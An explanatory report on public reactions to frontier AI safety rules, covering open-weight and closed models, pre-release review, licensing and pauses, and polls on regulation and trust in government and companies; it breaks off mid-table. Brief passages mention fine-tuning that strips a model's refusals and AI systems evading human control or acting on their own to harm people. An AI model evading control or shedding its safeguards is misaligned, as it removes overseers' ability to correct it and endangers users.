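# Public reactions to AI safety rules: distrust of companies and government, unequal access, and open models

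## The proposals and the people reacting to them

Since 2023, companies, researchers and governments have proposed limits on the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models. Some proposals would require safety tests before a model's release, some would reserve the strongest models for approved users, and a few would slow development. Members of the public have responded by answering opinion surveys, commenting online, signing petitions, protesting and voting. Their most common objections concern the power of large companies and government, unequal access, and models that anyone can download.

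### Frontier, closed and open-weight models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, notes that this standard is relative, so a model can drop out of the category when stronger ones appear. The Center puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly ahead, but says Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Chinese firms DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are also building frontier models.

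A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers called weights. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* describes them as billions or trillions of dials that an algorithm adjusts during training until the system can predict text, and whose final settings hold much of what the model has learned. Anyone with the file of weights and enough hardware can run the model.

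The developer of a closed model keeps the file of model weights on private servers. Users reach the model through an app or a programming interface, so the developer can refuse a request, watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model posts the file for anyone to download, run and modify. Many people call such models open source, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that most developers who publish weights do not release the training data and code.

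Publishing a model's weights is irreversible. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which hinders casual users, but anyone who saved a copy can still run it or post it elsewhere. A company can fix a closed model for all its users at once, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot make anyone install an update. Built-in safeguards are also unreliable, because a user can train a model further on new examples (fine-tuning) until it stops refusing harmful requests. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that open-weight models "come with no undo button", and add that well-meaning users sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident. A safety test can therefore keep a dangerous open-weight model out of circulation only if it is done before publication.

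### What each proposal would stop, and who would decide

The mildest kind of pre-release review is voluntary, like the scheme President Trump set up in his order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. A developer may give federal agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to select. The director of the National Security Agency determines which models the scheme covers, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. The scheme cannot formally block a release, and the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licence. Some observers doubted from the start that companies could refuse, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the scheme a de facto involuntary licensing regime.

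Required review applies to every developer above a certain size, but proposals differ on what happens after a bad result. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's proposed evaluator, which could not block a release, with Anthropic's plan, under which the government could. Anthropic's plan (2026) covers four dangers: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could worsen the other three. Developers would test their own models and also bring in an independent evaluator. A government agency could then fine a developer, bar it from deploying more models until it corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic also suggests ways to limit the agency's power, such as letting it act only on a fixed list of violations or only through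 the courts.

Under licensing, a developer needs permission before releasing a model, whereas an agency with only the power to block has to act to stop a release. OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, now before Congress, would require approval before any advanced model's release. Two other current bills, the SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, would also give a new regulator in the Commerce Department power to block dangerous models.

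Any such rule needs a test for who it covers. Lawmakers mostly go by the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Many also add a financial test that exempts small firms.

| Law or proposal | Training compute | Money test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, strictest tier | 10²⁵ FLOP | None, and the EU's AI Office may add smaller models | Enacted 2024 |
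| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Training compute costing $100 million | Vetoed 2024 |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Developer's revenue of $500 million a year | Enacted 2025 |
| Michigan HB 4668 | None | $5 million of compute for the model, and $100 million for all the developer's models over 12 months | Pending as of June 2026 |
| Anthropic's plan | 10²⁵ FLOP | $500 million a year in AI revenue, or $1 billion in research spending | Proposed June 2026 |

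The choice of threshold greatly affects how many models a rule covers. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that, as of May 2026, only three models had passed 10²⁶ FLOP, while about fifteen more lay between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. A threshold ten times lower would therefore have covered about six times as many models, before applying any financial test. Size is also an imperfect guide to danger, which Governor Gavin Newsom gave as a reason for vetoing SB 1047. He warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. The state laws in force are in any case mild. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarises those of California, New York and Illinois as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

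Under vetted access, the developer closes a model to the general public, checks who applicants are, and admits only some of them, such as security researchers. The burden falls on users, and the developer normally decides who gets access, as Anthropic did when it restricted the release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. Export controls restrict access by country or citizenship, and the US government sets them. Since 2022 they have limited Chinese laboratories' access to advanced AI chips, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department applied them to AI models as well.

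Limits on open weights would stop a developer from publishing a model's weights but still let it offer the model as a service. Özcan and colleagues want developers to open an advanced model only if there is credible evidence that its risks can be contained. It is not settled who would judge that evidence. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard, so one company may freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release.

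A pause is the broadest proposal because it would halt the training of new models as well as their release. The best-known call for a pause, an open letter from March 2023, was addressed to all AI laboratories. The later "Pacing the Frontier" letter, from employees of the leading companies, is more cautious. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for tools to slow development if that ever becomes necessary.

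### Events from 2023 to 2026

The dates of the laws below follow CSIS, and those of the July 2026 letters follow Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*.

- March 2023: Elon Musk and well-known AI researchers called for a pause on "giant AI experiments" and for independent regulators, according to techyes' *Elon Musk and top AI researchers call for pause*.
- October 2023: President Biden signed the order printed in Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which set safety standards and reporting duties for developers.
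- June 2024: The European Union enacted its AI Act.
- September 2024: Newsom vetoed SB 1047.
- January 2025: President Trump rescinded Biden's order, and DeepSeek released its open-weight R1 model.
- September 2025: California enacted SB 53, and New York followed with the RAISE Act in December and Illinois with SB 315 in 2026.
- April 2026: Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and restricted its release.
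- 2 June 2026: Trump signed the order on voluntary review.
- 10 June 2026: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for required testing in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.
- 12 June 2026: The Commerce Department applied export controls to Claude Mythos and its sister model Claude Fable, and Anthropic temporarily withdrew both.
- 26 June 2026: OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request.
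- 17 July 2026: Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights.
- 24 July 2026: Microsoft and other companies defended open models in a letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership".
- 28 July 2026: Employees of frontier companies published "Pacing the Frontier".
- August 2026: The Trump administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework but declined to make it public.
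- September 2026: Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would let Washington block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, as reported by Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- December 2026: The MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act joined a revised FRONTIER Act in Congress, and the White House gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

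### Four groups called "the public"

Claims about what "people" think of these measures rest on four quite different groups.

Of the four groups, only survey respondents can represent a whole population, and only if the pollster drew the sample well. They include people who would never post a comment or sign a letter. But they answer a question somebody else wrote, often about a policy they have never heard of, and changing the wording can affect the results.

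Many online commenters explain their views at length, so their comments are useful for understanding the reasoning behind an objection. But the comments are poor evidence of how common that objection is, because one person can post fifty times and people who don't care don't post at all.

Signing, protesting or voting takes effort, which is some evidence of how strongly people feel, but their motives can be hard to determine. The Center for American Progress sees growing distrust of AI behind the anger at data centres, though a person may oppose a data centre over noise or electricity bills and have no opinion about testing models. Signatories' affiliations also need checking, since those who signed "Pacing the Frontier" work for the companies that build frontier models.

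Finally, some companies and commentators claim to speak for users. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values". The 235 companies behind the July letter on open weights warned against leaving critical technology "in the hands of a few providers". They include Nvidia, which sells AI chips, and Amazon, which rents out computing power. A commercial interest doesn't refute an argument, and they may well be right, but neither statement is evidence of what users want.

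### The four objections

- Safety rules protect large companies, because the biggest firms help to shape them and can afford to comply while smaller rivals cannot.
- Government cannot be trusted to decide which models are released, because officials may be incompetent or may use the power to reward friends and punish enemies.
- Restrictions create two classes of user, because selected people and institutions get the strongest models while everyone else makes do with weaker ones.
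- Open models make restrictions futile, because whatever a rule holds back will soon be available for anyone to download.

People often voice these together, but they are separate beliefs. Take a law that requires every frontier model to pass a safety test before release. Somebody might object only that the test costs more than a young company can pay. Exempting small firms, as Anthropic's thresholds would, meets that complaint, even though a government agency still has the last word. (It doesn't help with suspicion of motive. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance.)

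A second person might accept the cost but fear how officials would act on the result. After the June withdrawal of Anthropic's models, a commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* took roughly this position, agreeing that government should be able to block unsafe models but condemning the existing system as "arbitrary" and "post-hoc". An exemption for small firms would not address this objection, but clear criteria and a right of appeal might.

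The complaint about two classes of user depends on who can use the model during the test. It applies in full if chosen partners already have access, but most of it no longer applies if nobody outside the company does. Someone who thinks the test is cheap, honestly run and equal for everyone may still call it pointless, because they expect a developer beyond the law's reach to publish the weights of a comparable model.

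The last objection is in tension with two of the others. If open models quickly match whatever the test holds back, the test cannot shield large companies for long or keep ordinary users far behind. Someone could still hold all three objections by arguing, for example, that the rule would ruin small domestic firms in the meantime, but that claim needs its own evidence. The remedies also conflict. Extending the test to every developer, however small, would make it harder to evade but would also strengthen the complaint about large companies.

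## How much restriction people say they want

Most Americans say that AI is developing too fast and that government has done too little to regulate it. Far fewer want to stop development, at least when pollsters offer safety standards as an alternative. News organisations, universities and campaign groups have all found this. But the size of the majorities depends heavily on how the question is worded, and opinion in some other countries is more divided.

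### Standards, a ban or no regulation

The most direct comparison of these options comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely US voters on 10 and 11 June. The institute mostly used forced-choice questions, which make respondents pick between stated alternatives instead of agreeing or disagreeing with one. It compared three policies, two at a time:

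- Guardrails: companies would have to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models, including measures to stop the models from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control.
- A ban: building systems more powerful than today's would be illegal "for the time being", until research proved them safe.
- No regulation: developers would face no new rules, and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity.

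Respondents preferred guardrails to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to the ban by 66% to 21%. When the institute left guardrails out, respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. The rest were not sure. Support for the ban was therefore about two-thirds lower when respondents could choose guardrails instead. The institute interprets the 63% as a rejection of no regulation more than a call for prohibition, which seems right.

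Given a choice between guardrails and no regulation, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose guardrails. The parties differed more when the choice was between a ban and no regulation, with 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans choosing the ban.

The poll took place eight days after President Trump signed his order on voluntary review. Respondents preferred requiring companies to submit their most advanced models for government review before release, by 65% to 22%. Support was lower among voters aged 18 to 34, at 50%. Respondents also wanted government rather than companies to lead on safety standards, by 62% to 24%.

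The 78% figure warrants some caution. The AI Policy Institute writes that it attached the counterargument to its central questions, but in the full wording in its *AI Toplines* (2026), the no-regulation option mentioned no benefit, such as faster innovation or a lead over China. The guardrails option did mention bioweapons and loss of control.

Other questions in the same poll did include objections. For example, before asking about government tests for national-security risks, the institute told respondents that critics feared too much government influence over private companies and slower American development. Respondents then supported the tests by 59% to 23%, the lowest support for any of the eight versions of federal oversight that the institute tried.

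### Weighing safety against other aims

A choice between two policies doesn't show which part of a policy people care about. Someone might favour government safety standards because they value safety, or because they distrust companies. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) separated such motives with a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of a proposal and measures how much each one affects people's choices. They surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025.

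The experiment worked like this:

1. Each respondent saw two invented proposals for regulating AI, side by side. A proposal had three features: its aim (protecting people's safety or strengthening innovation), its authors (government authorities or technology firms) and its level (national or international).
2. Software set each feature at random, ruling out only pairs of identical proposals.
3. The respondent chose one proposal and rated both on a seven-point scale. Everyone did this nine times: three times each for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare.
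4. The researchers calculated how often people chose the proposals with a given feature, averaging over all the other features.

Across about 128,000 choices, safety proposals came from governments and companies equally often, so any difference in support between safety and innovation proposals must come from the aim itself. A single choice can't show this, because someone who prefers a government's safety proposal to a company's innovation proposal could be responding to either the aim or the author.

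Safety proposals won about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so a proposal in those pairs won half the time on average, whatever its aim. When the aims differed, people chose safety about 60% of the time (solving 0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × *p* = 0.56 for *p*). Their preferences for government over companies and for international over national rules were about a quarter as strong.

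The 60% figure mixes people who always chose safety with people who cared more about another feature and people who barely read the proposals, so it doesn't mean that 60% of people favour safety and 40% favour innovation. About 39% of the sample failed an attention check that told them to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok" in a list of news sources. People also chose whichever proposal came first 55.8% of the time, so position on the screen mattered about as much as safety did. The order was random, so this could not bias the results towards either aim. The results also barely changed when Lundgren and Tallberg left out everyone who failed the check.

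The countries differed considerably:

| Country | Aim | Who should write the rules | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, Germany | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| United States | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |
| Brazil | Safety | Technology firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |
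| China | Leaning to safety, but possibly by chance | Government | National |

Some of these national results are uncertain. Online panels underrepresent people with little education, so the survey firm gave extra weight to those it had. In India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, it counted some respondents as 16 or 17 people each. Without any weights, the preference for safety in China and India became statistically significant.

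People who saw AI as a risk to society preferred safety more strongly. Left-right ideology made little difference. Respondents with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs still preferred safety, but by a margin 8.5 points smaller than among people with none of those advantages.

The experiment is of limited use for judging the proposals that governments are now debating, because none of its invented proposals mentioned testing, licensing or withholding a frontier model. It shows what people want regulation to aim at, but not whether they would accept a particular rule.

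### The pace of AI and the amount of regulation

Both of these surveys used opt-in panels, whose members volunteer to answer questionnaires. A probability panel recruits at random from the population, so it can include people who would never have volunteered. Pollsters using random samples have mostly asked simpler questions about AI, but their samples are more trustworthy.

AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability panel on 24–28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. The share who said too fast was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. Another 27% said the pace was about right, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

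Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a similar result. In its February survey, 63% said "too quickly", 2% said "too slowly", and only 19% said the pace was about right. Pew also recorded a "not sure" answer, which 16% gave. The surveys were seven months apart, so the comparison is rough, but uncertain people seem more likely to say "about right" than "too fast" when they have to pick an answer. The two surveys also suggest that the surge of attention to AI risk in September did little to change this opinion.

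The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March for *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). In the survey, 65% said that government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% said it had done too much. Even among the small group who expected AI's effect on the country to be very positive, 43% said that government had done too little.

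The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds a second wave of 1,320 adults, surveyed in June and July. The share answering "too little" rose to 68%, an increase small enough to be due to chance, and the share answering "too much" stayed at 8%. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), which asked a similar question in March, 74% of adults said that government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI, up from 69% a year earlier.

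But people can want more regulation for many reasons, and testing frontier models would address only some of them. A law on bioweapons and cyberattacks, for example, would not help a truck driver who expects to lose work to self-driving trucks. When Annenberg Public Policy Center researchers asked about AI's effects in thirteen areas of life, people were most pessimistic about privacy, children's safety online and jobs. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

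### Slowing down, stopping and competing with China

The September poll behind CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, so apparently many people who fear the technology still want to have it.

By contrast, a poll for the Future of Life Institute (2025), the campaign group that published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, found that just under two-thirds of US adults supported an immediate pause on developing advanced AI until someone proves it safe. But nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so many people must have supported both. The ban in the AI Policy Institute's poll had much the same condition, and 63% chose it over no regulation but only 21% chose it over guardrails. People therefore prefer a pause to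 no regulation, but for most of them it is not the first choice.

Fox News (2026) surveyed 1,002 registered voters, drawn at random from a national voter file, on 15–18 May. Most voters (80%) said AI regulation should prioritize protecting the public, while 19% said it should prioritize promoting innovation. Republicans were only slightly less likely than Democrats to choose protection (77% against 83%). Of all voters, 77% said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation.

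A majority of registered voters in a US poll preferred stricter AI rules even if the country might lose its lead to China as a result, which is another common argument against such rules. The polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 voters on 3–7 April 2026, and Swartz (2026) reports the results in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Republicans were less enthusiastic, but more of them wanted regulation than opposed it.

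In an earlier survey by the same firm, in March 2025, a majority wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress, and a majority also preferred stricter rules at home. Similarly, the AI Policy Institute's respondents said by 71% to 17% that keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage mattered more than giving developers freedom to innovate. Many people apparently don't think that leaving companies unrestricted is the same as strengthening the country.

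Still, the Change Research question presented losing the lead only as something that could "potentially" happen. That is easier to accept than a definite loss, such as a Chinese model finding weaknesses in American power grids first. Respondents might well answer differently if they thought the lead was already shrinking.

### How the alternative changes the answer

The clearest evidence that wording matters comes from questions about data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI models. In its June poll, the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between a ban on data centres in their area and an alternative, and changed only the alternative between versions of the question.

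When the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban and 21% chose the data centres. When the data centres' AI systems had to meet safety and security standards, support for the same ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose the data centres.

The safeguards in the second version included job protections such as worker retraining, so some people may have changed their answer because of jobs rather than AI safety. But the comparison still shows why a figure such as "57% want to ban data centres" means almost nothing without the rest of the question.

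The same goes for regulation in general. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (August 2026) reported that 59% favoured strict regulation because of AI's potential risks and 25% favoured minimal regulation to promote innovation, a much narrower margin than 78% to 8%. The Rutgers question included a reason for each option, and its lighter option was minimal regulation rather than none.

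| Poll | Restrictive option | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory guardrails | No regulation | 78% to 8% |
| Fox News | Protecting the public | Promoting innovation | 80% to 19% |
| Rutgers | Strict regulation because of risks | Minimal regulation to promote innovation | 59% to 25% |
| AI Policy Institute | Temporary ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | 63% to 17% |
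| AI Policy Institute | Temporary ban on more powerful AI | Mandatory guardrails | 21% to 66% |
| AI Policy Institute | Ban on local data centres | Data centres without AI rules | 57% to 21% |
| AI Policy Institute | Ban on local data centres | Data centres with guardrails | 38% to 47% |

Which of these questions is most useful depends on the choice Congress faces. The 78% is the relevant figure if the choice is between a safety law and no law, while the Rutgers figure is closer if it is between a strict law and a weak one. It is misleading to apply a figure from one choice to another, for instance by citing the 63% as support for a ban when guardrails are also an option.

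### Who answers, who asks, and who agrees

Pollsters who use opt-in panels try to make their samples resemble the population by weighting, or counting some respondents more heavily than others. The AI Policy Institute weighted its sample by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote. Weighting cannot correct for traits the pollster leaves out, such as comfort with technology. The institute's margin of error of 4.2 points also understates the uncertainty, because it covers only the chance variation in random samples, and these respondents were not selected at random.

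The question about AI's pace gives a rough idea of how much the type of panel matters. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71% of respondents to an Economist/YouGov poll in May said AI was moving too fast. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, and its figure is seven or eight points above those of AP-NORC and Pew. Part of the gap may come from differences in dates and wording. On this question, at least, all three polls found a majority despite the difference in panels.

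A sponsor can influence a poll without misreporting anything, because it chooses the questions and which answers to put in the headline. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a pause and reported majority support for one. The AI Policy Institute's title for its report, *The AI Safety Majority*, suggests its sympathies, but it also published the full wording of its poll, so others can criticize it. A Democratic and a Republican polling firm ran the Fox News survey together. Respondents to that survey and to the AP-NORC and Annenberg surveys also favored caution, so campaigners cannot have invented the general result.

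Agreement bias, the tendency of some people to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them, makes the highest numbers less reliable. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", and 84% agreed that Congress should address the risk of losing control. The second statement opened with the claim that this risk is serious, so people who doubted the risk but wanted Congress to look into it had no good answer.

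Another 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. Yet only 21% chose the ban on more powerful systems when guardrails were also an option. The two policies differ, since a system can be more powerful than today's without being smarter than humans, but the gap is a good reason not to treat the 82% as support for a halt. Lundgren and Tallberg's finding that people in all seven countries support regulating AI also comes from an agree-or-disagree question. Average agreement ranged from 4.8 out of 7 in India to 5.6 in China, and agreement bias may have raised these scores too.

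### Opinions formed on the spot

Many people will answer a question about a policy they have never considered. Survey researchers call an answer with no settled view behind it a pseudo-opinion. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group that polled 2,444 US adults shortly after the first pause letter, warned that questions about AI might produce pseudo-opinions.

Rethink Priorities repeated other pollsters' questions to see whether the answers held up. YouGov had found 58% to 61% support for a pause on some AI research, depending on the wording. One YouGov version said that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter calling for a pause. Rethink Priorities instead wrote that "some" had signed and added that others disagreed, to reduce demand effects, in which respondents give the answer they think the researcher wants. Its poll found 51% support and 25% opposition. Wording may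 not explain all of the difference, because another YouGov version also mentioned opposition and still found 60% support.

Other answers varied more between polls. In January 2023, Monmouth University found 55% support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Three months later, Rethink Priorities found 70% support with a very similarly worded question. Only 9% of adults in the Monmouth poll expected AI to do more good than harm, compared with 48% in the Rethink Priorities poll. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have brought hostile robots to mind, and offered fewer answer options. The 39-point gap on such a general question is a reason not to put much trust in the exact figures from either poll.

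Rethink Priorities also found that 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, though 70% wanted the new agency. Support for regulation was widespread but apparently not very strong. In the 2026 Rutgers survey, half of adults said they were worried about AI, so worry has probably grown.

Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both of its 2026 waves, so it could check whether answers about AI were mostly made up on the spot. If they were, the same people would give very different answers a few months later. Annenberg measured stability with a correlation, which is 1 if everyone keeps the same position relative to everyone else and 0 if the first answer doesn't help predict the second.

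The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.55 for local data centres. Opinions about AI's effects were about as stable as people's reports of how often they had used AI in the past month, for which the correlation was 0.66. Some of the movement must have been real change, particularly on data centres, where opposition rose from 49% to 61% in four months. The Annenberg Public Policy Center gives no such correlation for its question on regulation, but the overall result for that question hardly changed.

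The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland tested whether people support regulation only because they have never heard a good argument against it. It gave 1,202 adults from opt-in panels a briefing and then arguments for and against each proposal, which experts from both sides had reviewed. The survey ran from 30 July to 7 August 2025.

In the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), between 59% and 69% of respondents found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the warning that too much caution would hurt innovation. The arguments in favour convinced 77% to 84%, so many respondents must have seen merit on both sides. In the end, 79% wanted certain AI programs to pass a government test before use, almost the same as the 81% in a similar survey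 in 2024. Support was slightly higher among Republicans (84%) than Democrats (81%).

This is good evidence that support lasts after people hear counterarguments, but the tests were for programs that make decisions about people's lives, in areas such as hiring, banking and healthcare, not for frontier models. The briefing may also have favoured regulation a little. In its questionnaire, the Program for Public Consultation (2025) told respondents that some of the people concerned about AI were directly involved in developing it, which most readers would take as a reason for concern.

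### Which findings hold up

The belief that AI is moving too fast has the best support. A majority holds it in random samples, in opt-in panels and in both parties, whether or not people can answer "not sure". Few people think AI is moving too slowly. In another Fox News poll, 60% of registered voters said AI use was moving too quickly and 6% said too slowly.

The preference for binding rules over no rules is nearly as well supported. Every pollster found it, and it held up when the AI Policy Institute's questions included objections and when the Maryland survey presented longer arguments. But the polls of random samples mainly show that people want more regulation of some kind. The evidence that they want mandatory review of frontier models before release comes mostly from a single opt-in poll by an organisation with a point of view. The 65% to 22% result is probably right about which side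 is ahead, but a poll of a random sample that spelled out the downsides could easily find a smaller lead.

Majorities support a ban or a pause, but most of that support disappears when people can choose safeguards instead. People's willingness to risk falling behind China has been tested less. Change Research found it two years in a row, but respondents could easily discount that risk.

Views on who should regulate are much less settled than views on whether to regulate. The AI Policy Institute's respondents preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by a wide margin. But when Fox News let voters assign responsibility to both, 54% said the technology industry should have a great deal of it and 51% said the same of the federal government. In the conjoint experiment, the preference for government grew by three or four points after the first set of questions, an increase about as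 large as the preference itself, so some respondents were probably still making up their minds as they answered.

Americans are also divided over international rules. Respondents to an AI Policy Institute poll supported shared safety standards with other countries by 55% to 26%, after reading that coordination with allies would make the standards more effective. When Fox News asked voters whether the United States should coordinate with other countries or act independently, they split 51% to 49%.

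Claims about age are the least reliable, because the polls conflict. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 73% of voters over 65 were more concerned than excited about AI, against 41% of those under 35. But in the second Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, younger adults were more pessimistic, with 47% of those under 30 expecting AI to affect the country badly, compared with 30% of those over 65. The results conflict even on the simple question of pace. Fortune reports more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60, while the Fox News poll found that voters over 65 were more likely than those under 30 to say that AI was moving too fast.

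## Whom people trust to control AI

Most Americans lack confidence in the federal government to regulate AI and in companies to develop it responsibly, but they still want more regulation. When pollsters ask who should control AI, more people choose government than companies, and independent experts are usually chosen more often than either.

### What distrust can mean

People can doubt an institution's competence, honesty or motives. Someone who thinks members of Congress don't understand AI doubts their competence, while someone who expects a company to hide a failed safety test doubts its honesty. Someone who thinks a skilled and truthful company would still put profit ahead of safety doubts its motives. These doubts have different remedies. Better engineers could make an agency more competent, but they wouldn't reassure anyone who thinks the agency serves the industry. *Conditional Values*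 (2026), a paper on the sources of attitudes towards AI, argues that trust in technology companies, trust in regulators and trust in scientific experts are not interchangeable.

Most polls collect a single overall rating, but a few questions deal more directly with doubts about honesty or motives. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 76% of adults said businesses were not transparent enough about their use of AI. In a May 2026 poll, reported in CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, large majorities thought AI companies were encouraging people to use AI to gain power and replace human workers. Smaller majorities also thought the companies wanted to advance science and medicine or make everyday tasks easier, so many people must see both good and bad motives in the same companies.

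Distrust is also different from having no opinion. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked whether the people and organisations leading AI development represent the respondent's interests. 5% said yes, 47% said no, and 46% said they didn't know enough to answer. A year earlier, 5% had said yes, 37% had said no, and 54% hadn't known enough. So the growth in distrust came, on balance, from people who previously had no view.

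Some poll questions miss distrust of both parties because they don't offer it as an answer. When Fox News asked voters in April 2026 which party would handle AI better, 51% said the Democrats and 46% the Republicans. But in the AP-NORC survey that Labow describes, 39% of adults said neither party could be trusted on AI.

Indifference to AI is becoming a less likely explanation for why some people trust nobody on it. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the share of Americans who put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026. It was still far below the share who chose the cost of living, at 61%.

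### Confidence in government and companies

Pew Research Center surveyed a random sample of 5,119 adults in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. The share with little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly was 59%, the same as in 2024.

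Other polls give similar figures for government. In January 2026, 63% of registered voters told Fox News they lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that has barely changed since 2023. In the CBS News poll, two-thirds of adults thought government policy would probably or certainly not ensure appropriate use of AI. The polls used different wording and kinds of sample, so their agreement is good evidence that about two in three Americans doubt the government on AI regulation.

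The figures for companies vary more, because pollsters ask about different companies and different tasks. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Gallup and Bentley University instead ask each year about businesses that use AI, which could include a bank that screens loan applications. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but above the 2023 and 2024 levels.

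Young adults account for much of the decline. Among those aged 18 to 29, the share with at least some trust in businesses fell from 30% to 20% in a year, and the share with no trust rose from 29% to 41%. Trust also fell among Republicans, from 41% to 35%, though they remained the most trusting political group.

In the largest survey, the polling firm YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic, an AI company, in November and December 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). Only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed. The federal government and international bodies each got 20%, state and local government 19%, and independent experts 43%.

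Anthropic has an interest in these results. It also uses the page that reports them to promote its own plan for independent testing, and a public that trusts experts more than companies makes that plan look popular. But the 15% figure is unflattering to Anthropic, and surveys by organisations with nothing to sell have also found little trust in AI companies. The other 85% don't necessarily distrust AI companies, because Anthropic included people who skipped the question or answered "don't know" in the total. The sample also came from an opt-in panel, which can bias the results even when the sample is as large as this one.

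### How the parties changed places

Pew's figure for government rose by only five points between 2024 and 2026, but that small change conceals two large ones in opposite directions.

| Little or no confidence in | Party | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government to regulate AI effectively | Republicans | 70% | 61% |
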